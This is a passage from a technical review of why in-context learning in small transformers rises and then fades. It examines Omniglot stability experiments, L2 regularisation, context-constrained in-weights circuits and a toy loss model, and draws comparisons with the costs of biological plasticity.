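The wave task is weaker evidence than it seems, because its drift rule changes two things at once. Each new state mixes the old one with a small share of a random draw, and over many steps those draws average out. As α rises, the waves therefore change more slowly and also become more alike. Under the rule as the 2025 version of the paper gives it, the standard deviations of amplitude and phase shrink in the long run by a factor of

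$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\alpha}}$$

The differences between waves shrink to a third of their original size at α = 0.8 and to 7 per cent at α = 0.99. At α = 0.99, a model that memorised a single average wave would have a typical error of only about 0.09, whereas fitting a wave to ten examples whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a typical error of about 0.24. Memorising is much more accurate here, but partly because the waves vary so little (in Lange and Sprekeler's terms, σ_p has fallen). The Omniglot task avoids this problem, because about half the characters have each label at every level of stability below 1, and even a frozen set of labels is random.

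The Omniglot scores also reflect a model's confidence, not only its strategy. Suppose labels change at random at every step, so memory is useless, and prompts are right 75 per cent of the time. The best a model can do is give the prompt's label a probability of 0.75. This strategy relies entirely on context, but it scores 0.74 rather than 1. The same strategy scores 0.97 at ρ = 0.95 and 0.5 at ρ = 0.5. So when labels change quickly, a model that scores lower with less reliable prompts may be less sure of its context rather than relying more on its weights. The sharp fall near α = 1 is better evidence of a change in strategy, because the reliability of the prompts stays the same.

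### How often a stored label is still correct

The network doesn't see every character at every step, so a stored label can be out of date by the time its character reappears. This may explain the cliff, even though a label at α = 0.95 has a 97.5 per cent chance of staying the same from one step to the next. The following calculation, which is not from the paper, estimates how out of date a stored label would be.

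With 128 queries per step and 1,623 characters, each character is the query about once every 12.7 steps. Only queries teach the network a character's true label. A character's label is the same as it was k steps earlier with probability

$$\frac{1+\alpha^{k}}{2}$$

because the correlation between the two labels is α^k. Setting k to 12.7 gives the chance that a stored label is still correct when the character next comes up, if the network stored it perfectly the last time. The table also shows the result for a network whose stored labels lag ten queries behind, or about 127 steps.

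| Stability α | Average time between flips | Stored label correct, one query behind | Stored label correct, ten queries behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 steps | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 200 steps | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| 0.999 | 2,000 steps | 0.994 | 0.94 |
| 1 | never | 1 | 1 |

When the prompt is right 95 per cent of the time, copying from it is far more accurate than remembering at α = 0.95 and still slightly more accurate at α = 0.99. Memory overtakes it only when α exceeds about 0.992, where a label lasts for roughly 240 steps on average. If the network lags ten queries behind, α has to exceed 0.999. If prompts are right 99 per cent of the time, α has to exceed 0.998 even for a network with perfect one-query memory. Copying from the prompt is therefore more accurate over almost all of the range from 0 to 1, and memory overtakes it only in the last few thousandths.

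*Environmental change and the rate of phenotypic plasticity*, a 2022 review, similarly argues that predictability for an organism depends on both the environment and how quickly the organism's plastic response works. For the transformer, it depends on how quickly the weights can adjust to a change and how often each character comes up. A fact that changes once a year is much more stable for a model trained on it daily than for one trained on it every few months.

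The one-query estimate overstates how accurate memory would be, as Ku and colleagues' results show. At α = 0.999 and ρ = 0.95, a network with perfect one-query memory would be right 99.4 per cent of the time from memory alone, yet the networks trained on the full set of characters still relied more on their context. The most obvious reason is that gradient descent needs more than one update to store a label, because each update changes the weights only a little and updates for other characters can partly undo it. A lag of ten queries would be enough to bring memory's accuracy below 95 per cent.

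The researchers also lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, along a cosine curve. If the curve ended near zero, as is usual, updates in the last 5,000 steps were at most about 2.5 per cent of their full size. The labels kept changing at the same pace, so at α = 0.999, a label stored 5,000 steps before training ended was right barely more than half the time by then. Weights that barely change can still hold a label that never changes, but they can't follow one that changes every 2,000 steps. This would make the cliff at α = 1 steeper than it would be with a constant learning rate.

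It might also help explain what happened when Ku and colleagues reduced the number of characters to 100. These networks saw each character more than once per step on average, and at first they relied on memory. Later their scores moved towards ICL, although stored labels should have been more accurate than the prompts. The researchers attribute this order to how hard each strategy is to learn relative to the other. But as updates got smaller, the stored labels would also have become less accurate. The score compares a model's answers with the current labels, so outdated memories would no longer count as IWL.

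Two other simplifications matter less. The calculation ignores variation in the length of the gaps between queries. Allowing for it raises the figure at α = 0.95 from 0.76 to about 0.80 and barely changes the others. The calculation also treats copying and remembering as alternatives, when an ideal model would combine them. Suppose memory is right 94 per cent of the time and the prompt 95 per cent, and that their errors are independent. When the two agree, they are right 99.7 per cent of the time, so an ideal model would be nearly certain. When they disagree, the prompt is right only 55 per cent of the time, so the model would be almost undecided. As the task became more stable, such a model would shift gradually from relying on the prompt to relying on memory, rather than replacing one with the other at a single point.

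The exception at ρ = 1 also fits the calculation. If the prompt is always right, memorised labels can be as accurate as the prompt but never more accurate, however stable they are. Copying also removes nearly all of the error that could drive the network to memorise. This is the reverse of the earlier effect, in which stored answers weaken the signal for learning to copy. At ρ = 0.95, a model that only copies is wrong on one training prompt in 20, and these errors keep pushing it to store the true labels.

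Biologists have noticed something similar in organisms. *The reliability of environmental cues shape learning and selection against deleterious alleles* (2025) notes that plasticity can slow genetic adaptation by weakening selection. An animal that copes well by adjusting its behaviour gains less from an inborn solution.

The preference for context at ρ = 1 may not last if training continues. Each of Ku and colleagues' runs covered 6.4 million prompts. Singh and colleagues' two-layer networks, which also had fixed labels and accurate prompts, were still moving away from ICL between 3 million and 20 million prompts.

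### Does it cost anything to keep an ability that is no longer needed?

Ku and colleagues see the exception at ρ = 1 as a difference from biology. Biologists often assume that staying plastic takes resources, for example to build sensors or gather information. In a perfectly stable environment, an organism with a fixed trait wouldn't need those resources, so it should outcompete a plastic organism, even one that always made the right choice. The transformers showed no sign of such a disadvantage from plasticity.

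But the cost of plasticity is much less certain in biology than this contrast implies. *Condition dependence and the paradox of missing plasticity costs* (2023) calls the frequent failure to find a cost an important unsolved paradox. *Phenotypic Plasticity in Arabidopsis thaliana Is Fitness‐Neutral* (2026) studied thale cress, a small plant that geneticists often use, and found no cost with either competition or added fertiliser. It also cites a collection of 207 analyses of plants, only 27 of which found a cost.

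*Evolution of thermal tolerance and phenotypic plasticity* (2022) used an evolution experiment to test more directly whether plasticity has a disadvantage. Populations exposed to fast temperature fluctuations became 1.5 to 2.9 times as plastic as their ancestors. When the researchers moved them to stable temperatures, where the extra plasticity should have been a disadvantage, their growth didn't fall markedly.

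Plasticity may still reduce fitness. A plant that responds to the gas ethylene has to make receptor proteins for it, and *Characterization, costs, cues and future perspectives of phenotypic plasticity* (2022) counts this as a fitness penalty, although it considers the penalty for carrying unused genes or sensory machinery negligible in most cases. The searches may also have missed penalties because, as *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XI* (2012) points out, they examined traits already known to be very plastic. Such traits probably evolved their plasticity because the penalty was small. In the 2012 paper's simulations, even fairly small penalties were enough to select against plasticity.

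A transformer would save no computation by losing its ICL ability, because it carries out the same attention calculations on a given prompt whether or not an induction head contributes anything useful. An unused ability could still reduce the capacity available for other functions if they need the same weights. This effect might be larger in a small network than in a large one, but the preference score doesn't measure it.

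An organism can also lose plasticity that does not reduce its fitness. *Phenotypic plasticity explains apparent reverse evolution of fat synthesis in parasitic wasps* (2021) simulated a genetic switch that turned fat production on or off depending on how much fat was available. In an environment that was always rich in fat, the switch produced the right response, and the model included no fitness penalty for maintaining it. The switch still decayed rapidly, because mutations accumulated in a part of the system that selection no longer protected.

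A transformer has no random mutations, but training continues to change its weights. If a model gets all its answers from memory, its errors no longer produce updates that preserve an induction head, and updates made for other reasons could damage the head. Many training methods also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which would weaken anything that the gradient doesn't maintain. ICL could therefore disappear in a stable environment even if keeping it uses no extra resources. The wasp simulation is a better guide to this possibility than the usual argument about resources.

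The comparison with Waddington's flies is looser. His flies kept the trait when he took away the heat shock. The equivalent for a transformer is the IWL test, in which the prompt contains no matching example, but Ku and colleagues scored their models on prompts that conflict with the training rule. They also kept stability constant within each run, so no model learned to copy in a changing environment and then had to adjust to a stable one. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield came closer by switching transformers from varied to repetitive data partway through training, but they changed how often items recurred, not how long an answer stayed correct.

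## Does in-context learning fade when training continues on unchanging data?

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's transformers lost in-context learning (ICL) after the researchers changed the training data. In 2023, Singh and colleagues showed that a transformer can also lose ICL when the data never change. They trained the standard 12-layer network from 2022 on the Omniglot task, using 1,600 characters with fixed labels. Every training prompt was bursty, so the network could answer each one by copying a label from the context.

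The networks first learned to do this, and their accuracy with reassigned labels rose above chance. It then peaked and declined until the ability had disappeared. The training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, did not reveal this decline because it kept falling throughout. Meanwhile, the score on the test for in-weights learning (IWL) rose slowly.

Chan and colleagues had already seen ICL decline in some of their runs, but only when part of the training data was not bursty, which gave those networks an obvious reason to memorise. When all prompts were bursty, ICL showed no sign of fading. But these runs stopped after 500,000 steps, before ICL had even reached its peak in this setting. Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times as long. At 32 prompts per step, that makes 1.6 billion prompts. (The paper's appendix gives 640 million, which is an arithmetic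 slip.)

The standard ICL test can miss the early part of the decline. In shorter runs with 12,800 classes, Singh and colleagues also tested the networks with swapped labels, so that the context and the stored answer disagreed. The networks learned to follow the context more than half of the time, then followed it less and less. Their accuracy with reassigned labels didn't visibly fall over the same period. These networks were starting to rely more on stored answers while they could still learn from context, so the weaker form of replacement came before the stronger one.

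### What changes the rise and fall

Singh and colleagues varied the network and the data to see whether ICL would last. They ran each setting only twice, but the two runs always looked alike. The table compares each change with the standard set-up, except that it compares more exemplars with fewer.

| Change | Peak of ICL | Decline after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | no consistent effect | about the same |
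| Longer vectors (a wider network) | higher | slower |
| 12,800 classes instead of 1,600 | higher | slower |
| Up to 20 exemplars per class instead of 10 | higher | faster |
| 160 exemplars per class instead of 20 | lower | faster |
| Zipf exponent of 1 | much later | slow |
| Zipf exponent of 2 | no ICL | none to measure |
| Inputs made from language-model tokens | lower and earlier | faster |

The most informative comparison for predictability is between a network trained on 12,800 classes with 20 exemplars each and one trained on 1,600 classes with 160 exemplars each. Both training sets had 256,000 image-label pairs, and each image appeared equally often. But with 1,600 classes, each label was the right answer eight times as often. ICL was weaker in that network and faded faster, even though the wider variety of images in each class should have made the classes harder to memorise. ICL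 seems to depend more on how often a class and its label recur than on how often the network sees the same image.

Variation within classes also affects long runs differently from short ones. Increasing the number of exemplars per class from 10 to 20 raised the peak of ICL, as the 2022 experiments would suggest, but made the later decline steeper. Reddy's account, in which variation promotes ICL by slowing memorisation, explains the higher peak but not the steeper decline.

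The Zipfian results cast further doubt on the idea that a moderate skew lets a network keep both abilities. At an exponent of 1, Singh and colleagues' network also had both ICL and IWL for a time, but ICL then began to decline. The combination that Chan and colleagues saw after 500,000 steps may therefore have been temporary. At an exponent of 2, where the most common class makes up about 61 per cent of the data, the network relied on IWL from the start.

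To get closer to language, Singh and colleagues replaced the drawings with vectors that represent the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. They grouped similar tokens into 3,200 classes of five, such as the tokens for Britain, England, Madrid, Spanish and "Espagne", and gave each class an arbitrary label. They built eight such datasets from four sizes of LLaMA. ICL was harder to obtain than with drawings, and for at least one random starting point it never appeared. Whenever it did appear, it later faded. This shows that transience doesn't depend on images, but the networks were still small transformers trained on arbitrary labels rather than text.

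### Penalising large weights preserves in-context learning

The most effective way to stop the decline was L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{prediction}}+\lambda\sum_j w_j^{2}$$

The w_j are the individual weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. As Singh and colleagues increased λ, ICL declined more slowly, and at some values it didn't decline at all during the run. When λ exceeded 0.0001, the penalty restricted the network so much that ICL faded again and IWL never developed.

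Singh and colleagues infer that copying requires smaller weights overall than memorising. This is plausible, because one matching procedure works for every character, while a memorised solution has to store something about each one. They compare the result to grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training data later switches to a general rule. Regularisation can encourage that switch. Transience is the opposite change, from in-context learning to a solution stored in the weights.

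However, the networks that kept ICL under the penalty learned little or no IWL, and some that had begun to memorise labels later forgot them. Singh and colleagues got both abilities in one network only by stopping training at the right time.

The result also rules out the explanation that the unused copying mechanism weakened because training gradually shrinks any weights the data don't maintain. ICL faded in the standard runs, which had no penalty on weights, and adding a penalty helped preserve it.

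Singh and colleagues suspected that in-context learning (ICL) competes with memorising for space inside the network. To test this, they penalised large weights in only one part of the network at a time. Penalising the attention layers, which copying depends on, did not stop ICL from fading. Penalising either the image network, which turns drawings into vectors, or the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) reduced the decline. MLPs are the blocks between attention layers that process each position separately, and earlier research had located stored facts in them. Because the MLPs and the image network probably do the memorising, these results are good evidence that memorising contributes to the loss of ICL.

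This is weaker evidence that ICL and IWL compete for space, because making memorising harder would help ICL whatever the reason for the conflict. The effect of width is more specific to competition. Wider networks have longer vectors, which leave more room for both kinds of information, and their ICL reached a higher peak and faded more slowly. To test whether wider networks are simply better at ICL, Singh and colleagues trained some networks on data that only ICL could solve and others on data that only IWL could solve. Extra width consistently improved IWL but not ICL. If width mainly helps memorising, reduced competition is the most likely reason that ICL lasts longer in wide networks. In 2025, Singh and colleagues examined what happens to the circuits themselves.

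### Why memory might win when both strategies work

Singh and colleagues suggest that a network may still memorise when copying already solves every training prompt, because copying never works quite perfectly. The softmax function gives every position some share of the attention, however small, including positions that hold irrelevant items.

A simple calculation, which is not from the paper, shows the size of the effect. Suppose three of the eight pairs in a prompt match the query, and that their attention scores exceed those of the other five by s. The share of attention that goes to the matching pairs is

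$$\frac{3e^{s}}{3e^{s}+5}$$

This is 98.9 per cent when s is 5 and 99.99 per cent when s is 10, but it never reaches 100 per cent. The remainder brings in a little information about wrong labels. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, so it keeps falling as the network grows more confident, even after accuracy has reached 100 per cent. If memorised labels can make the network slightly more confident than copied ones, training will slowly favour memory.

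If this suggestion is right, memory would have only a tiny advantage, which could explain why the shift takes so long and why a small penalty on weights is enough to prevent it. The training loss did level off at a higher value in the penalised runs. But Singh and colleagues didn't test the suggestion. A network can make the leak arbitrarily small by increasing its attention scores, and later layers can strengthen a slightly blurred answer. A memorised answer never reaches a probability of exactly 1 either. The suggestion therefore depends on memory reducing the remaining error faster than copying does, which these experiments didn't measure.

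### Why in-context learning lasted in the stability experiments

Ku and colleagues' results seem to contradict these findings, because their networks kept a strong preference for the context when labels never changed and prompts were always right. But their runs were much shorter. It is fairer to compare the runs by number of prompts than by number of steps, because the batch sizes differ.

| Omniglot experiment | Steps | Prompts per step | Total prompts | Times each character is the query |
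|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ku and colleagues | 50,000 | 128 | 6.4 million | about 3,900 |
| Chan and colleagues | 500,000 | 32 (assumed) | 16 million | 10,000 |
| Singh and colleagues, 2023 | up to 50 million | 32 | 1.6 billion | 1 million |

Chan and colleagues don't give a batch size in their main text or appendix, so the table assumes the one Singh and colleagues used in the same set-up. Ku and colleagues' runs correspond to only 200,000 of Singh and colleagues' steps, or 0.4 per cent of the longest runs. ICL hadn't yet peaked at that point in the 2023 experiments, so the ICL that persisted in Ku and colleagues' runs might still have declined with longer training.

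The length of training can't be the whole explanation, because Ku and colleagues also saw ICL give way to IWL in other Omniglot runs with permanent labels, within the same 6.4 million prompts. Networks with perfect prompts still relied more on the context at the end, so the shift must have occurred in networks whose prompts were sometimes wrong. Those networks kept making errors when they copied from the context, which pushed them to memorise. Without such errors, the shift should take longer.

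The set-ups differ in other ways too. Ku and colleagues' prompts contained two labelled characters instead of eight, which leaves fewer irrelevant items to distract attention. They also trained with AdamW, an optimiser that can shrink weights, and the results with L2 regularisation suggest that this would help ICL survive. But their labels were only 0 or 1, which should be easier to memorise than 1,600 different numbers. Longer runs of the same experiment would show which of these differences matter.

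### The same pattern in other tasks

Other researchers have since found that ICL rises and then falls in quite different tasks. In most of these tasks, memorising is clearly more accurate on the training data than using the context alone, so a decline is less surprising than in Omniglot, where both strategies can answer every training prompt.

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains. A Markov chain moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Each chain had ten states and its own set of probabilities, and the training data came from a fixed collection of between 4 and 2,048 chains. To predict the next state, a model can count how often each transition has occurred in the context and estimate its probability as

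$$\hat{p}(i\to j)=\frac{1+n_{ij}}{10+n_i}$$

where n_ij is the number of moves from state i to state j so far, and n_i is the number of moves from i to any state. This works for any chain, including new ones. Alternatively, the model can work out which of the training chains produced the sequence and use the probabilities it has stored for that chain.

After 400 states, each state has come up about 40 times on average, so counting still gives only a rough estimate. If the true probability of a move is 0.1, the estimate is typically off by about 0.05. Stored probabilities can be much more precise, but only for the chains in the training data.

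With 128 training chains, the error on new chains dropped suddenly after about 600 steps, when the model began to count transitions. The error on new chains then rose again, while the error on the training chains kept falling. Park and colleagues found this pattern mainly with 32 to 1,024 chains. *Understanding the Transient Nature of In-Context Learning*, a workshop paper on the same kind of task, calls this a "window of generalization". It concludes that ICL requires sufficiently diverse data, and that it will fade if training can reach a solution that fits the training data better but doesn't generalise.

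When Park and colleagues reduced the number of states from ten to two, the window disappeared, and models almost never came to rely on counting transitions, even with 2,048 chains. A two-state chain has only two independent probabilities to store, compared with 90 for a ten-state chain.

Width had the opposite effect from the one in Omniglot. When Park and colleagues made the vectors four times as long, models needed 16 times as many chains, 1,024, before they relied on counting. They attribute this to the larger model's greater capacity to memorise. The disagreement may come partly from how the two groups compared models. Park and colleagues gave every model the same amount of computation, so wider models trained for fewer steps, while Singh and colleagues followed their networks by training step. When Park and colleagues instead compared models after the same number of steps, larger ones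 did better on new chains. So it is unsafe to assume that ICL will last longer in a larger model.

A much smaller network shows the same rise and fall. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) trained a transformer with one attention layer and an MLP to classify points on a sphere. Each point gets the label of the nearest of five hidden class vectors. Given 30 labelled points in the prompt, the network predicts the label of another. The researchers limited the training data to m different sets of class vectors, then tested the network on new sets.

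With only two sets, the network memorised them almost immediately and barely developed ICL. With 4, 8 or 16 sets, ICL appeared and then faded. In a longer run with 16 sets, accuracy kept improving on the familiar sets while it fell on new ones. With 512 or 2,048 sets, ICL was much more persistent, even though the network saw about 4 billion prompts. But the network may not have had room to memorise so many sets. By a rough count, it has about 500 weights, and storing 512 sets of class vectors requires more than 5,000 numbers. A larger network might have memorised the sets and lost ICL.

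Transience doesn't depend on induction heads either, so their decline can't explain every case. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found transience in several tasks, including one in which a one-layer transformer never forms an induction head.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, went further and studied models that cannot develop new internal features: kernel machines, which predict from a fixed measure of similarity between prompts, and networks whose internal features keep their random starting values. The task is linear regression. Each prompt gives examples of inputs and outputs that follow a hidden linear rule, and the model has to predict the output for a new input. The training data contain a fixed set of rules. Their theory predicts that kernel machines first learn to handle new rules, then lose this ability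 once they have enough data. In the random-feature networks, the error on new rules was lowest after roughly a million prompts and rose again after about ten million.

They explain this by the order in which these models learn simple and complicated parts of the same solution. If the training rules average out to zero, an early approximation of the memorising solution is

$$\hat{y}\approx\frac{d}{L+d+1}\sum_{i=1}^{L}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_{\text{query}})$$

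where d is the number of input dimensions and x_i and y_i are the examples in the prompt. The model weights each example's output by how closely its input lines up with the new one. Nothing in this formula refers to a particular training rule, so it works for new rules as well. Further training adds more complicated terms that depend on the exact set of training rules. These terms reduce the error on the training rules and increase it on others. On this view, ICL in the regression task is an unfinished form of memorising, and it fades without any competition between separate circuits. The account is harder to apply to Omniglot, where a memorised label doesn't build on information from the context at all.

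Turnbull and Simon then tested the idea on 12-layer transformers, which do develop their own features. According to the theory, these transformers should memorise by using statistics such as kurtosis, which describes how often extreme values occur. The researchers trained each model on 256 fixed rules and varied the rules' kurtosis. With ordinary random rules, the transformers first generalised and then memorised. Reducing the kurtosis to 30 per cent of its usual value delayed memorising. When the researchers removed the kurtosis, the transformers continued to handle new rules until the end of training, even though they still trained on 256 fixed rules.

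## What takes the place of in-context learning inside the network?

To find out what happens to the circuits when in-context learning (ICL) fades, Singh and colleagues reproduced the effect in 2025 in a network small enough to analyze in detail. It has two attention layers with eight heads each, vectors of length 64 and no MLPs. They trained it on 12,800 classes of Omniglot characters. Each prompt contains two labelled characters and a query, and one of the two always belongs to the query's class. Each class again has a fixed label, so the network can answer correctly either by copying the label from the prompt or by remembering it from training.

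ICL appeared and then faded, as in the 12-layer networks of 2023. The network had learned almost no in-weights learning (IWL), the obvious candidate to replace it. When the prompt didn't contain the right label, the network produced it 0.08 per cent of the time, even in a run 16 times as long as the main one, compared with 0.008 per cent for guessing.

### A stored answer that still needs the prompt

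The network had learned a hybrid strategy, which Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). It uses an association stored in its weights to pick the right label from those in the prompt. Suppose training always paired character X with 24, Y with 37 and Z with 41. The table shows what each strategy produces when the query is X.

| Prompt | Context | ICL | CIWL | IWL |
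|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training prompt | X 24, Y 37 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Right label beside the wrong character | Y 24, Z 41 | none | 24 | 24 |
| Right label absent | Y 37, Z 41 | none | none | 24 |
| Swapped labels | X 37, Y 24 | 37 | 24 | 24 |

On prompts like the second one, the final network ranked the right label above the other label in the prompt 98.7 per cent of the time. When the labels were swapped, it consistently gave the answer from training. The network could recognize the right label when it was in the prompt but could not recall it otherwise. Training probably put little pressure on the network to learn to recall labels, because the right label was in every prompt, and choosing between two labels is much easier than recalling one of 12,800.

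So the network only partly replaced in-context learning. It stopped using the pairing of characters and labels in the prompt, but it still used the prompt as a list of possible answers. The swap test alone can't distinguish CIWL from pure IWL because both give the same result. To do that, a researcher has to remove the correct label from the prompt.

Pure in-weights learning can be stronger with other training data. When the data had 1,600 classes and only five drawings of each, in-context learning never appeared and pure in-weights learning was somewhat stronger. Adding MLPs to the network strengthened it considerably.

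A hybrid like this isn't always the final stage either. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, trained a similar two-layer network on a task in which each character has three possible labels, one for each of three hidden rules. The labelled examples in a prompt all follow the same rule, but the query's own class needn't be among them, so the network has to work out the rule. It went through three stages:

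1. It ignored the context and guessed among the query's three possible labels, with 30 to 40 per cent accuracy.
2. It combined these stored labels with the list of labels in the prompt, without checking which character each one belonged to. Accuracy rose to about 75 per cent.
3. It used the full pairings in the prompt and reached 100 per cent.

The second stage works partly by elimination. In a simplified version of the task with two rules and no repeated labels, a label that belongs to another character in the prompt can't be the query's. Ruling out such labels raises the expected accuracy from 50 to 79 per cent when there are eight classes and four examples. The hybrid was a step towards full use of the context here, whereas in Singh and colleagues' network it appeared after the network had reached full use of the context. This difference makes sense, because the hybrid can answer every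 prompt in their task but not in this one.

### The second layer stays the same and the first layer changes

For ICL, the two layers form the usual induction-head circuit. The first layer marks each label with the character before it, and the second copies the label whose character matches the query.

In CIWL, the second-layer heads attend to the label that was paired with the query in training, whichever character it is next to in the context, and copy it. To confirm this, Singh and colleagues disabled all but one second-layer head and varied how much attention that head gave to the correct label. The network's answers followed the change almost exactly, whichever head they left on.

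A one-layer network learned CIWL as well as the two-layer network did, but never learned ICL. Yet in the two-layer network, the second layer depended heavily on the first. The researchers measured this by removing the first layer's contribution to the second layer's queries, keys or values, one at a time. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| First layer's contribution removed from | Accuracy on the CIWL test |
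|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.7% |
| Queries | 95.4% |
| Values | 59.3% |
| Keys | 57.5% |

Keys and values carry information about positions in the context, so the first layer must be doing something important to the labels there. While ICL was strong, some first-layer heads attended from each label to the character just before it. Later, the first-layer heads attended from each label to itself. Singh and colleagues believe that these heads translate a label into a description of its typical character, although they could not verify this directly.

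If this account is right, the first layer always attaches a description of a character to each label. During the ICL phase, that character is the one beside the label in the prompt. During the CIWL phase, it is the one that the label accompanied in training. In both phases, the second layer can compare the query with these descriptions and copy the label whose description fits best.

Singh and colleagues tested this division between the layers by combining parts of the network from different points in training. They first replaced the second layer and output weights in every saved copy of the network with those from the end of training. This hardly changed the results, except early in training, before any circuit had formed. A copy from the ICL phase still learned from context, even though its second layer now came from a network that no longer did. They then kept the first layer from an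 earlier point in training and used later versions of the second. The combined network behaved as the original had at that earlier point. So changes in the first layer account for nearly all of the switch.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* describes the induction head's role as diminishing when ICL fades. This result refines that description. In this network the complete circuit does stop working, but its second half is still used for a different strategy.

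It is less clear how eight small heads can hold 12,800 associations. On average, each head gives about 80 per cent of its attention to the right label, but the heads respond differently to individual prompts. Sharpening one head's attention improves that head's own answers but often makes the whole network worse. Singh and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that the associations are spread across several heads.

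### Learning to remember can help a network learn to copy

The shared second layer also helps to explain why ICL appears at all in a network that later loses it. Singh and colleagues trained a new network on prompts in which characters received new labels every time, so only ICL could work. The network stayed for a long time at the error expected from guessing between the two labels in the prompt. ICL had appeared quickly in training with fixed labels, where memory was also useful.

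They then repeated the training on changing labels, but with the second layer fixed as it was at the end of the standard run. The network now learned ICL quickly. This also suggests that a network that has lost ICL keeps half of the machinery needed to relearn it.

This test had a possible flaw, because the standard run's ICL phase might have left traces in the second layer. To rule this out, the researchers trained another network only on prompts that CIWL could solve and ICL could not. They took its second layer from different points in training and again trained the rest of the network on changing labels. Second layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million prompts allowed ICL to develop, while earlier and later ones did not. The earlier ones had presumably not learned enough to be useful. Singh and colleagues suggest that the later ones had become too specialised for CIWL.

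CIWL helps ICL develop, but not the reverse. When Singh and colleagues stopped the first layer from attending to the previous token, ICL could not form, but CIWL developed on almost the same schedule as before. They also tested whether ICL appears because some heads happen to start out close to the right configuration. In the main run, three first-layer heads attended to the previous token. When the researchers disabled those three heads from the start of a new training run, ICL still appeared, only slightly later.

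Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". In this network, the fixed labels first helped ICL to develop and later displaced it, which complicates the idea that predictable data discourage ICL. However, ICL never appeared if CIWL had already fully formed. Some networks don't need this help. Ku and colleagues' four-layer transformers learned to use their context even when every label was random at each training step, although there were only two possible labels.

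### A toy model of the two strategies

Singh and colleagues condensed this account into a small mathematical model. It has no attention and no prompts, only four vectors that gradient descent adjusts towards target values. The vector a represents the first layer's role in ICL, and d represents its role in CIWL. The vectors b and c represent parts of the second layer that both strategies use. Stars mark the targets. The loss is

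$$L=\left(\lVert a^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\mu_1\right)\times\lVert d^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every element of one vector by every element of the others. Such a product only comes out right if all its vectors are right, just as a circuit only works if all its parts are in place. Each part of the formula has a separate role:

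- The first squared difference is the error of ICL, and the second is the error of CIWL. The formula multiplies them because either strategy can solve the task, so reducing one error makes the other less important.
- The offset μ₁ gives CIWL a lasting advantage. Even if the ICL error is zero, the loss still contains μ₁ times the CIWL error. If the CIWL error is zero, the whole product disappears.
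- The last term represents competition for the first layer. It is large only when a and d are both large, and α sets its strength. (This α has nothing to do with stability or the Zipf exponent.)

The calculation below, which is not from the paper, shows how these parts interact. A strategy's error is 1 before the model has learned it, and the competition term has size α when the model has learned both strategies. The first column uses the values from Singh and colleagues' simulation, μ₁ = 0.1 and α = 0.1.

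| What the model has learned | Loss with μ₁ = 0.1 | Loss with μ₁ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither strategy | 1.1 | 1 |
| ICL only | 0.1 | 0 |
| CIWL only | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the simulation, d has 160 elements and the other vectors have 20 each, which makes CIWL slower to learn. ICL therefore comes first and removes most of the loss. The remaining loss of 0.1 keeps pushing d towards its target, and b and c, which are already in place, help it get there. As d grows, the competition term drives a back towards zero, so ICL declines, slowly at first. The value of a that minimises the loss is 91 per cent of its target when d is halfway to its own target, and 38 per cent when d reaches 80 per cent. This slow start resembles the long period in which the real network had both abilities.

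In the simulation, CIWL also got slightly worse for a short time while ICL was forming. Singh and colleagues went back to the transformer's training curves and found a similar dip. That is some evidence for the model, since they had not built it to produce the dip. But they put in CIWL's lasting advantage by hand, so the model shows that a small advantage is enough to make ICL fade but doesn't explain where the advantage comes from.

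### Identical images keep in-context learning alive

When μ₁ = 0, neither strategy has a lasting advantage. Once the faster one has removed the loss, nothing drives the model to learn the other. Singh and colleagues therefore looked for a change to the data that would make copying as accurate as CIWL in the long run.

They suspected that CIWL had the advantage because it matches the query to a fixed label, while ICL matches it to another person's drawing of the same character, and this drawing varies from prompt to prompt. So they made the matching drawing in the context identical to the query. Each class still had 20 drawings, so the labels were no easier to memorise. ICL now persisted after it appeared, and the network eventually followed the context on every swapped prompt.

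The labels in the standard prompts are always correct, but the network can use them only if it recognises which character matches the query. Some drawings of different characters look alike, so even a correct label can be an uncertain cue. An image identical to the query removes that uncertainty. Ku and colleagues varied the cue's reliability by making some labels wrong, whereas this experiment changes how well the network can match the query to a correct label. In both cases, ICL lasts when copying a label from the prompt is about as accurate as recalling it from the weights.

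The labels here were completely stable, so stability alone does not make a network stop using its context. The stored solution also has to improve on copying in some way.

This result also bears on the 2023 suggestion that memory replaces in-context learning because attention always leaks slightly to irrelevant items. Leakage is unlikely to explain CIWL's advantage in the two-layer network, because CIWL also uses attention to fetch its label and so leaks too. The difficulty of matching different drawings is a better explanation, though leakage could still matter in networks that learn pure IWL.

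Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) independently found the same benefit in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*. They trained a GPT-2-type transformer from scratch on images and labels. A tenth of their prompts contained no match for the query, which gave memory an advantage over ICL. Even so, exact copies of the query in the other prompts made ICL stronger and less transient, and a single copy was enough. On three datasets of more complex images, ICL appeared only when prompts contained exact copies.

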